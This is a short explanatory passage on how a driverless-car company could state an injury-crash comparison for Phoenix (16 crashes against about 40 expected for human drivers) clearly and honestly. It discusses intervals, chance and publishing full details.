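> Over 20 million miles in Phoenix, our driverless cars were in 16 crashes that injured someone. Human drivers would have been in about 40. We haven't driven far enough to compare deaths.

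This keeps the event, the distance, the place, the count and the comparison. It has no decimals, and readers can see that there were 24 fewer crashes and that the number fell by more than half. The last sentence makes readers less likely to assume that deaths fell by the same proportion. The company should publish the full statement alongside it, with the software version, the weather and the interval.

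Neither version would satisfy someone who has just read about a terrible crash. The company would also have to explain what its car did and whether a careful driver would have done better. Koopman would prefer companies to rely on openness and accountability instead of repeating that their cars are safer than human drivers.

The short version can leave out the interval only when the difference is clear without it. Here even the top of the interval would mean 26 crashes, well below 40. If the numbers were 3 and 5, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 3 or fewer crashes about a quarter of the time, so the company should add that the difference could be luck.
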